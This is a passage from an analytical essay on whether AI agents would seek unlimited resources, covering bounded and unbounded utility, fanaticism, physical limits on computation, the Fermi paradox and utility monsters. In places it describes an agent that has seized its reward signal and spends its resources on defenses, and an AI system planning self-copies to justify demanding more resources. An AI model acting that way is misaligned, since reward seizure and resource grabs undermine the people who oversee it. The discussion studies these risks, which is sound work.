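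The conflict gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a gamble pays $+1, -3, +9, -27, +81, \dots$ with probabilities $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \tfrac1{16}, \tfrac1{32}, \dots$. If we weight each prize by its probability and add them in pairs from the start, the pairs contribute −0.25, −0.56 and so on, so the gamble looks worse than nothing. If we count the first prize alone and pair up the rest, the contributions are +0.5, +0.38, +0.84 and so on, so it looks better than nothing.

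Russell and Isaacs blame Lin's loss on a similar violation. They defend the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which implies that if an agent would prefer one option whatever it learned, it should prefer that option now, even if there are infinitely many things it might learn. Lin would keep her ticket whatever the other one paid, yet she sets out to trade it. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the principle when there are finitely many possibilities also apply when there are infinitely many.

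Their principle rules out endless doubling of utility, but it doesn't strictly require bounded utility, because it allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. For example, someone could prefer any increase in the chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to any increase in the chance of visiting a park. An agent could likewise regard having some pleasure as infinitely better than having none, but its utility couldn't keep doubling forever with each larger computer.

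A defender of unbounded utility can instead restrict which gambles are allowed. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader argued that unbounded utility is fine as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the sums to converge. Christiano replied that our actual uncertainty already seems to behave like the St. Petersburg gamble for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes changing the standard axioms to permit unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs are unsure, partly because some unbounded preferences seem sensible. For example, someone might prefer a chance of a longer life to a dollar, however small the chance, if the life were long enough.

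### Fifty thousand swaps

The difficulty arises even with finitely many outcomes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$. Each further swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1 percent.

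Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has only about a 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$ chance of getting $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and so dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that stopping after ten swaps would have given ten billion years with a probability above 0.99.

Different utility functions stop at different points:

| Utility from $r$ years | Swaps accepted | Final prize in years | Chance of getting it |
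|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | all 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| $\log(1+r)$ | 999 | $10^{999}$ | 37% |
| $r/(r+100)$ | 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| $1-e^{-r/100}$ | 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |

The logarithmic agent stops swapping only because this devil's prizes grow too slowly. If each swap squared the prize, starting from ten years, the agent's utility would roughly double every time and it would never refuse.

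Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must be at least one of *timid*, *reckless* or *non-transitive*. A timid agent sometimes refuses a slightly riskier gamble no matter how much larger the prize is. A reckless agent would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. An agent with non-transitive preferences might prefer each ticket to the one before without preferring the last to the first. For agents that maximize expected utility, being timid amounts to having bounded utility, and being reckless to having unbounded utility.

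Non-transitive preferences can make an agent easy to exploit. If it prefers each new ticket to the last but prefers the original to the final one, it will pay a small fee to get the original back, and the devil can then offer the same trades again.

Ignoring very small probabilities mostly moves the problem to the cutoff. An agent that values every year equally but ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 would accept 11,507 swaps. It would then have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a prize and would refuse the next swap, whatever it offered.

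Timidity leads to extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin. Tails brings an hour of misery in the first bet and an hour and one second in the second. Heads brings $10^{10}$ happy years in the first and $10^{80}$ in the second. If the utility of $10^{10}$ happy years is close enough to the agent's ceiling, the agent chooses the first bet to avoid a possible extra second of misery.

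A timid agent's choices can also depend on things it can't affect. Suppose an agent's utility is $1-e^{-r/100}$, where $r$ is the total units of happiness that ever exist. If there is no happiness elsewhere, creating 100 units here is worth 0.63. If distant galaxies have already produced 1,000 units, the same 100 units are worth about 22,000 times less. It seems odd that news about distant galaxies should make helping someone nearby almost pointless.

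### Wilkinson's case for always swapping

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that accepting every swap is less implausible than the alternatives. Its central example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, and spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that would be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. "Fanaticism" is the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough *finite* value is better than a modest value for certain. Together with a very weak assumption about gambles, it implies that funding the research is better.

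Most people intuitively favor saving the life, but Wilkinson thinks we should give this intuition little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a reason to distrust the intuition, but not evidence that fanaticism is right.

The first positive argument is that if a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it, a long enough series of swaps leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that someone could reasonably reject this premise and instead appeals to consistency across scales. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit for certain or a 90 percent chance of 2. With the bounded function $1-e^{-r/100}$, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.018 against 0.010. If both prizes are a thousand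 times larger, the certain 1,000 units are better, by 1.00 to 0.90. Wilkinson finds it implausible that multiplying every value by the same number should reverse the choice. However, anyone who accepts that extra resources matter less to a rich agent will expect such reversals, so the argument is stronger for moral value than for an agent's own preferences.

Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism makes choices depend on remote events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Russell challenges this kind of argument in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), and Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

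Wilkinson's defense is about moral choices, and it transfers poorly to an agent that wants only its own reward. When many people each take moral long shots, some will eventually succeed and benefit the world, but one person making a few large bets will probably lose. Wilkinson grants that this seems a good reason to reject fanaticism in choices about one's own life.

### Remote chances and the demand for resources

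Fanaticism makes unbounded utility a poor reason to predict steady expansion, because an agent with such a utility function might at any point risk everything on a remote chance of something vast. For example, an agent whose utility equals the number of galaxies it controls would stake a galaxy it already had on a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of $10^{31}$ galaxies, and would almost certainly end up with none.

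The agent might also spend its resources on hopeless research. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization at the limits of technology that is almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or keep looking for a way to reach infinite value. If any chance of infinite value outweighs every finite good, it will probably put nearly everything into the search and never stop. An unbounded agent could likewise spend its energy testing unlikely theories of physics instead of building more computers. In a problem called Pascal's mugging, it might even obey a stranger who promised an enormous reward, if it didn't lower its estimate of the chance that such a promise would be kept in step with the promise's size.

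Still, an agent that wants to pursue a long shot will often do better if it first survives and becomes powerful. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about humanity, whose best route to an infinite payoff is probably to flourish for a long time. An unbounded agent may therefore expand steadily for a very long time before it gambles. Even if the universe it can reach is finite, the remote possibility of a larger one can still guide its choices unless it is certain of that limit.

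A real program can't add up infinitely many possibilities, so its behavior would also depend on how many it included. It would pay up to 20 units for the St. Petersburg gamble if it included 20 flips, and up to 1,000 if it included 1,000.

Bounded agents can be distorted in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent has 10,000 units and a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The most it would give up to remove that risk depends on its utility function:

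| Utility from $r$ units | Most it would give up |
|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.01 units |
| $\log(1+r)$ | about 0.09 units |
| $r/(r+100)$ | about 1 unit |
| $1-e^{-r/100}$ | about 8,600 units |

The exponential agent would spend 86 percent of its wealth, because it is so close to its ceiling that the wealth has almost no other use. The agent with $r/(r+100)$ is much further from its ceiling and would give up only about one unit. A bound therefore makes an agent extremely cautious only once extra resources have become almost worthless to it. At that point, the agent might devote most of what it has to defenses, much as Michael Cohen and colleagues expect of an agent that has seized its reward signal.

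A bound keeps an agent from chasing unlikely fortunes, but it can also make unlikely misfortunes dominate the choices of an agent near its ceiling. Suppose the agent's records show that it has 1,000 units, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are wrong and it has only 100. With the exponential function, 20 extra units that arrive only if the records are wrong are worth more to it than 1,000 extra units that arrive only if they are right. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example, in which a utopia passes up a benefit to everyone to help a few people in case a conspiracy theory about its past is true.

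### Bounded utility is not bounded pleasure

An agent's utility can have a ceiling even if its pleasure doesn't. If an agent's pleasure $p$ can grow without limit and its utility is $1-e^{-p/100}$, the agent will risk less and less to get more pleasure. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as risk aversion about value itself. Conversely, an agent might never feel more than 10 units of pleasure at a time and still have unbounded utility if it cares about the total over an endless life or over any number of minds.

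A designer may therefore give an AI system a bounded utility function to keep it from staking everything on remote chances, without believing that pleasure stops mattering at some point. But if moral value has no bound, the system's choices will sometimes be badly wrong.

This matters most for suffering. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the badness of suffering has any limit, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Suppose a system's utility from $s$ years of suffering in the world is $-(1-e^{-s/100})$, which never falls below −1. The system would choose a 99.99 percent chance of a million years of suffering, and otherwise none, over 1,000 years for certain. The utility of 1,000 years is already so close to −1 that a 1 in 10,000 chance of no suffering outweighs the near certainty of another 999,000 years.

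## Physical limits on what more matter and energy could buy

Even an agent whose goals have no ceiling can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, because the universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. According to *A Map of the Universe*, a radio signal sent today will only ever pass about $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars, out of roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ in the observable universe. There is a small chance that physicists are wrong about this limit, and an agent with unbounded utility might stake a lot on that chance.

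### What the reachable stars could compute

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) estimated how much computing a civilization could get from all the stars it could reach. He assumed self-copying probes that travel at up to 99 percent of the speed of light, solar collectors around each star that capture most of its output, computers close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and no aliens in the way. His estimate is at least about $10^{85}$ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the reading group on the book, equates this with $10^{58}$ lives of human brains emulated in software.

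The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of memory at room temperature is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The Sun gives off $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules a second, enough for about $10^{47}$ erasures every second. If $10^{20}$ such stars each shine for $10^{18}$ seconds, they provide enough energy for $10^{85}$ erasures. A simulated life of 100 years takes about $10^{27}$ operations, so at one erasure per operation, that is enough for $10^{58}$ lives.

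Any of these inputs could be off by several orders of magnitude. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* counts four times as many stars but only $10^{42}$ operations per second from each, so its total over the same period would be about 25,000 times smaller. Bostrom regards his figure as a lower bound because it leaves out more efficient kinds of computing and other sources of energy. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the passage cites Krauss and Starkman's upper bound of $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ operations. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, also by Krauss and Starkman, concludes that no civilization can last forever if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

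If reward takes computation of this kind, an agent's capacity for it has a ceiling, so the third premise of the argument for endless acquisition is strictly false. But going from one star to $10^{20}$ stars takes about 66 doublings, and an agent that gains from every doubling has no reason to stop before the last one.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1, and after erasure it holds a 0 whatever was there before. The cell has become more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics something else has to become at least as much more disordered. The disorder, or entropy, that has to go elsewhere is $k \ln 2$ per bit, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Moving entropy into surroundings at temperature $T$ takes an amount of heat equal to the entropy times $T$, so the energy needed is

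$$E \geq kT \ln 2.$$

Colder surroundings absorb the same entropy with less heat. Space is now at about 3 kelvin, so erasing a bit and releasing the heat into space takes a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature.

Only erasing bits requires this minimum energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by saving every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backward to clear its memory. In principle, a small supply of energy could then support a huge amount of computing. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a machine still has to erase bits when it creates fresh memory or corrects errors, so even the best possible computer would eventually run out of energy.

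### How large one mind can be

No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth and about 8 minutes to cross one as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If one thought requires 100 signals to cross the computer one after another, the Earth-sized computer would need about 4 seconds per thought, the larger one about 14 hours, and one the size of the galaxy 10 million years.

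A unified mind therefore has to slow down as it grows, while separate copies can all run at full speed. We can combine this with the earlier formula for total reward. A computer with $c$ units of hardware, packed at a fixed density, has a width proportional to $c^{1/3}$. If the delay across the mind sets its pace, its subjective time per clock second is proportional to $1/c^{1/3}$, and its reward per clock second is proportional to

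$$\frac{i(c)}{c^{1/3}},$$

where $i(c)$ is the amount of feeling it has at each moment. The table shows what a million times more hardware would then do.

| If the amount of feeling is | Reward per clock second for one large mind changes by a factor of |
|---|---|
| the same at any size | 1/100 |
| proportional to $c^{1/3}$ | 1 |
| proportional to $\sqrt{c}$ | 10 |
| proportional to $c$ | 10,000 |

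A million separate minds of the original size would have a million times the reward in every row. So even if feeling grows in proportion to hardware, many small minds would get more reward from the same hardware than one big mind. The table doesn't apply to small computers, where heat and switching speed matter more than the speed of light. It also assumes that subjective time is what counts, which Mogensen disputes.

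A very patient agent might not mind the slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilization the size of a galactic supercluster. But if matter lasts $10^{34}$ years, there would be time for about $10^{25}$ crossings.

An agent that wants reward only for itself has much less use for the universe than one that wants as much reward as possible to exist. Take a human-sized mind running at human speed. On Bostrom's figures, keeping it going for $10^{34}$ years takes about $10^{59}$ operations, which is a millionth of what the light of a single star could power. Running a million times faster, it would use up the star. Unless larger minds feel more, or the agent counts its copies as itself, its main reasons to take anything beyond that are repairs, backups and defense. (Those could still be strong reasons, as they are for an agent guarding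 a reward signal it has seized.)

Distance also makes remote matter useless to an agent that stays at home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light leaving today can ever travel, about 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. Suppose a probe travels at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance $R$ and sends one signal home. The trip uses up $R/v$ of the budget and the signal uses $R$, so the signal arrives only if

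$$\frac{R}{v} + R \leq 16.6 \text{ billion light-years}.$$

Colonies can report back from only $1/(1+v)^3$ of the reachable volume, where $v$ is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is 30 percent at half the speed of light and about an eighth near the speed of light. Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet would therefore gain nothing from up to seven-eighths of the space it could reach. Olson expects such an agent to stop where colonies can no longer report back, since going further would still use resources. But if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, the expansion would continue past that boundary.

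Bringing the matter itself back is even harder. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization expanding at the speed of light could collect at most about 8 percent of the mass it could reach, and far less if it couldn't use dark matter and thin gas as fuel.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, so an agent might be able to compute more if it saved its energy until the universe cooled. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature of space will have fallen from about 3 kelvin to a final value of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. Each joule could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this is why we see no aliens. Advanced civilizations may have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the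 way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

The full factor of $10^{30}$ is probably out of reach, because a working computer warms itself and quantum errors stop falling once the temperature drops to around $10^{-8}$ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues compare several ways to use the energy in the ordinary matter of a supercluster. The first row below applies the same formula to using that energy now.

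| Strategy | Temperature (kelvin) | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| Spend it all today | 3 | $6 \times 10^{84}$ |
| Spread it over $10^{33}$ years | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | about $10^{90}$ |
| Run where quantum errors take over | $10^{-8}$ | about $10^{93}$ |
| Run near the final temperature of space | $10^{-30}$ | about $10^{115}$ |

Their paper gives $10^{80}$ for the second strategy, but its own figures for power and temperature imply about $10^{90}$. The third strategy would take more than $10^{44}$ years, and the fourth would involve pausing for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. If protons decay after about $10^{33}$ years, the second strategy is the realistic one, and the gain from waiting is a factor of about 400,000.

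The agent also has to care about the distant future. Even for a $10^{30}$-fold gain, waiting 1.4 trillion years is worthwhile only if the agent's annual discount rate and annual risk of losing everything add up to less than about 1 in 20 billion. An agent that counted only subjective time could sleep through the wait and not discount the gain for the delay, but it would still risk losing everything.

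In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the hypothesis wrongly assumes that the entropy from erased bits has to go into space. The universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium with each other, such as hot stars and cold planets, and these can absorb entropy too. An agent that erases bits uses up *negentropy*, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

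For example, suppose two tanks each need 1 joule to warm by one kelvin, and one starts at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. An ideal engine running between them can erase about $5 \times 10^{22}$ bits, putting the entropy into the colder tank, before both tanks reach 250 kelvin. The process releases no heat to the sky, so waiting for the sky to cool wouldn't improve the result.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that an agent has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. This seems right, and it removes most of the case for waiting now but strengthens the case for expanding. As space cools, even inert matter at a uniform temperature becomes useful, because an agent can build boxes from it, trap some of today's radiation inside, and later use the temperature difference between the boxes and the colder sky.

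On either account, an agent that wants as much computing as possible therefore has reason to secure matter early, before rivals take it or the expansion of the universe carries it away. It is less clear whether the agent should also wait to use the matter. Bennett and colleagues mention one reason to use it slowly. Realistic computers lose energy to a kind of friction, and the loss per operation is proportional to speed. Two machines at half speed do the same work as one at full speed but lose half as much energy. Even an agent satisfied with its present rate of computing could save energy by adding hardware, until errors in the slower machines outweighed the savings.

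A region under the control of such an agent might look almost untouched. Stars lose only about 0.07 percent of their mass as light over their lifetimes, so an agent that could convert matter directly into energy would have little reason to put them out. It might still leave machines behind to stop anyone else from using the region. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a ban on launching self-copying probes.

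### What the silent sky shows

Astronomers haven't seen any advanced agents spreading through space. This could be because such agents are satiable, or because there are no others to see. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) combined the scientific uncertainty about each step from star formation to a detectable civilization. It found a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe before accounting for the lack of detections, and a 39 to 85 percent chance afterward, depending on what counts as evidence. Accounting for the lack of detections mostly lowered the estimate of how often life begins and barely changed the estimate of how long civilizations last, because scientists are far more uncertain about the first.

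If expansion had already reached us, we also couldn't be here to see it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) models waves of self-spreading machines that make galaxies uninhabitable for observers like us. At a tenth of the speed of light, such waves would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Our existence alone is weak evidence of how full the universe is, and so of how rare insatiable expanders are, because even in a universe that is 99.9 percent full, observers find themselves only in places the waves haven't reached.

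Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. If these civilizations move at close to the speed of light, we might not see them until shortly before they arrive, because their light would reach us only slightly ahead of them. The estimate depends on a disputed assumption that evolution has to pass through several very unlikely steps.

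Slow expansion could also be hard to see because the spacecraft may be small and use little energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) describes machines spreading between stars as 10-kilogram probes. At a hundredth of the speed of light, each has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is tiny for a civilization that can build in space. Ivliev is replying to Sergey Popov, who argued that rational AI systems would see little point in expanding. Agents might also want to expand but fail. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that civilizations can't sustain exponential growth, a limit that doesn't depend on whether they would be satisfied with less.

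A rough calculation suggests that seeing no other agents is only weak evidence that advanced agents are satiable. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that all advanced agents are satiable and stay quiet, or that all of them are insatiable. We use the 38 percent chance that we are alone, and guess that we would have a 50 percent chance of seeing insatiable agents if they existed. The probability of seeing nothing is then 1 if advanced agents are satiable and $0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.5 = 0.69$ if they are insatiable. Seeing nothing therefore raises the probability that they are satiable from 50 to 59 percent.

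Real agents would probably vary in whether they can be satiated. This makes satiability a worse explanation for why we see no expanding civilizations, since a single insatiable one could expand far enough for us to see. In Hanson's model, we should expect even one other quiet civilization in the history of our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of them ever become expanding ones, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years on average.

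## Utilitarian arguments about who should get the resources

Even an agent that doesn't want vast resources might get them from people who think it should have them. Utilitarians judge outcomes by how much well-being they contain, so they would have a reason to give everything to super-beneficiaries.

### Nozick's monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick used this possibility as an objection to utilitarianism in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. "Utility" here means well-being, not a ranking of outcomes. Utilitarianism then seems to require all of us to sacrifice ourselves to the monsters, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

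Nozick's monster needs gains that don't run out as it gets more resources, much like the agent in the argument for endless acquisition. A huge capacity for well-being isn't enough. Suppose there are a million people and a million units of resources, and each unit keeps one person alive with a well-being of 1. A being whose well-being from $r$ units is $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-e^{-r/100})$ can be about as well off as all the people put together. But after about 921 units, it gains less than 1 from each further unit, so a utilitarian would leave the other 999,079 units with the people. If the being instead gained 10 from every unit, a utilitarian would give it all of them.

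Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that nobody can imagine such a being, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He thought we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't picture. But a large enough population can reach the same total well-being. Parfit described an enormous one whose members never suffer but have nothing except "muzak and potatoes". If ten billion people have excellent lives worth 100 each, a population with lives worth 0.01 each has more total well-being once it passes 100 trillion. Parfit called this population another utility monster, and he gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that it would be better than the ten billion people with excellent lives.

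The first monster may be easier to imagine than Parfit allowed, because every day of a million-year life could be like a good day now. However, Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, doubts that the value of good years adds up this way. Trading a guaranteed 50 more good years for an even chance of 100 years or immediate death seems unwise, perhaps because people can finish their most important projects in a normal lifespan, so later years add little. A designed mind could have projects that take a million years, so Chappell's example is weaker evidence about monsters than about humans.

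### Nine ways to build a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be utility monsters, though they prefer the more neutral term "super-beneficiaries". They list nine paths to superhuman well-being. Some make one mind's life better or longer, and others allow more minds to exist.

| Path | Main effect | Does it take more hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction: software copies itself quickly | More minds | Yes |
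| Cost of living: each mind needs little | More minds from the same resources | No |
| Subjective speed: more experience per hour | More life for one mind | Yes |
| Hedonic skew: more time in pleasant states | A better life for one mind | No |
| Hedonic range: pleasures beyond human ones | A better life for one mind | Unknown |
| Inexpensive preferences: wants that are easy to satisfy | A better life for one mind | No |
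| Preference strength: wants that matter more | A better life for one mind | Unknown |
| Objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship | A better life for one mind | Probably some |
| Mind scale: minds much bigger or smaller than ours | Either | Only for bigger minds |

A mind can be efficient without being insatiable. Like the agent that wants only fourteen stars to exist, a mind whose preferences take few resources to satisfy may have no use for a second computer. But a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences might still want hardware for billions more such minds.

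Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two kinds of path. A super-beneficiary is by definition an unusually efficient individual, but the first path on their list is that digital minds could soon outnumber us. A thousand digital minds that each used as many resources as a person and were equally happy would have a thousand times one person's well-being, but would be no more efficient than people. This is a good objection, although it doesn't weaken the total utilitarian's reasons for creating the thousand minds. Digital minds that needed fewer resources for the same well-being would be more efficient. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

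Mathers also doubts that one mind's best pleasure can be more intense than another's. Every mind that can feel has the same maximum, according to what Mathers considers one of the best accounts of how to compare feelings across minds. A commenter replied that engineers could copy a human brain and then strengthen its feelings step by step. The commenter also pointed out a problem with putting every mind on the same scale. If one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their best pleasure and another's is 40 times, no rescaling can make their best, worst and neutral points all match. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

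Preferences are no easier to compare. Giving every agent's preferences equal weight would mostly rule out super-beneficiaries of this kind, but Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital thermostat's preferences could then count as much as a person's.

Even the line between one mind and many can blur. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, describe six people about to share a pie. The first slice is worth 32 to whoever eats it, and each later slice is worth half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63. One of the six then announces that doctors will split them into 100 people next week. On one theory of personal identity, those 100 people already exist and currently share a body. Giving them the whole pie would cost the other five people 160 in total and bring the hundred 3,100. It would also raise average well-being from the pie, from 32 to 60. (The paper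 gives different figures for the average but reaches the same verdict.)

An AI system that planned to copy itself could use the same reasoning to demand more resources today. This seems a good reason to count the experiences happening now and ignore how many future people share them. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists whether to count subjects or experiences as an open question.

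Experts expect large numbers of digital minds to matter sooner than individual minds with enormous capacity for well-being. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Assuming that someone creates a digital mind by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years such minds would together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that individual minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, and nobody has a track record of forecasting anything like this.

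Caviola and Saad suggest that a digital mind might increase its capacity simply by getting more GPUs (the chips that run most AI systems) and paying for the electricity. This is more plausible for a mind's speed than for how much it feels at each moment.

### One giant mind or a million small ones

To see what is at stake, suppose that a mind with $c$ units of compute has a well-being of $c^a$. If we divide $C$ units equally among $n$ minds, the total is

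$$n\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^a = C^a\, n^{1-a}.$$

The table compares two ways of using a million units.

| $a$ | One mind with a million units | A million minds with one unit each | Effect on a single mind of doubling its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | no change |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | × 2 |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | × 2.83 |

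If $a$ is below 1, a total utilitarian (one who adds up everyone's well-being) should prefer the small minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that insects might then already have far more capacity for well-being than humanity does. If $a$ is above 1, a total utilitarian should put all resources into one giant mind. But if light delays slow large minds by a factor of $c^{1/3}$, the giant mind is better only if $a$ is above 4/3.

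Below 1, the formula implies that minds should be as small as possible, which can't be right if a mind needs some minimum amount of compute to feel anything. Suppose it needs $m$ units before it has any well-being, and then has $(c-m)^a$. The best size is then

$$c = \frac{m}{1-a},$$

or $2m$ when $a = 0.5$. Parfit made a similar point about the Repugnant Conclusion. People use up a lot of resources just reaching the point where life becomes worth living, so a vast population barely above that point would be a wasteful way to produce happiness.

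Digital minds that need few resources would weaken this protection. With $a = 0.5$, cutting the minimum to a hundredth makes the best population 100 times as large. Each member has a tenth of the well-being, but the total is ten times as high. If minds needed few enough resources, a total utilitarian would therefore favor a population closer to Parfit's drab one.

Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best. The formula shows that our size could be best without a special threshold or kink at our level, because a smooth curve can peak anywhere. But $m$ and $a$ would still need to have just the right values, and nobody knows either value.

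The first row of the table matters most for the demand for resources. When $a = 0$, a mind's capacity never grows, so an agent that cares only about its own well-being gains nothing from extra compute. A total utilitarian still gets a million times as much well-being from a million units as from one, provided that independent copies add experience. When $a = 0.5$, the selfish agent benefits from extra compute, but if acquiring each unit reduces its well-being by 0.001, it stops at 250,000 units. With the same loss per unit, a utilitarian who builds one-unit minds gains a net 0.999 from every unit and never stops.

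Total utilitarianism can therefore lead to endless resource acquisition even if nobody's capacity for reward grows with compute. An AI system or a human government could pursue total utilitarian goals without feeling anything itself.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much a total utilitarian should regret leaving the stars unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has perhaps $10^{13}$ stars. If each could power $10^{42}$ operations per second and a human brain takes $10^{17}$, the supercluster could support

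$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs about $10^{29}$ lives. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should make safety the first priority, ahead of building the necessary technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they could provide, while extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But a utilitarian AI system might give little weight to whether the survivors were human, as long as some civilization filled the galaxies with happy minds.

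The conclusion changes if the only people who matter are those who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut current lives short, by about 40 years on average in Bostrom's estimate. The stars would matter only if some of these people lived long enough to use them. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1 percent chance of that, given possible advances in medicine and AI.

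Whether such a person would have any use for a galaxy depends on how well-being grows with resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less money. However, Bostrom suggested that future people might use matter to enlarge their minds and extend their subjective lives, and he saw no clear reason why the benefits must diminish sharply. If they don't diminish sharply, even a small chance of enjoying them could be enormously valuable to people alive today, which would give those people a reason to hurry. Whether a single mind's capacity grows with compute therefore matters a great deal on this view, though total utilitarians can ignore it.

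### Testing other moral views on the monster

Person-affecting views give special weight to existing people. Their slogan, from the philosopher Jan Narveson, is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, we have no reason to create a monster, and a strong reason not to if it would harm people who already exist.

That protection disappears once the monster exists, because its interests then count as much as anyone's. Running an existing digital mind faster benefits that mind, so person-affecting views can support giving it more hardware even though they don't support making copies of it. Shulman and Bostrom also object that strict versions of these views give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that this doesn't refute the slogan's second half, because someone could deny that creating happy people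 is good while accepting that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person.

Some person-affecting views treat misery differently from happiness. They imply that we should avoid creating minds that would suffer terribly, even if people now alive must give up a great deal. But one version requires the future as a whole to contain at least as much happiness as suffering, so we might have to create many happy super-beneficiaries to offset suffering that we can't prevent.

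Maximizing *average* well-being removes the reason to make more copies, since a million equally happy minds have the same average as one. But it makes a single giant mind more attractive. With a million units of compute and $a = 0.5$, one mind using all of it has a well-being of 1,000, while a million minds using one unit each have an average of 1. The giant mind is better for any $a$ above zero, whereas on the total view it is better only if $a$ is above 1.

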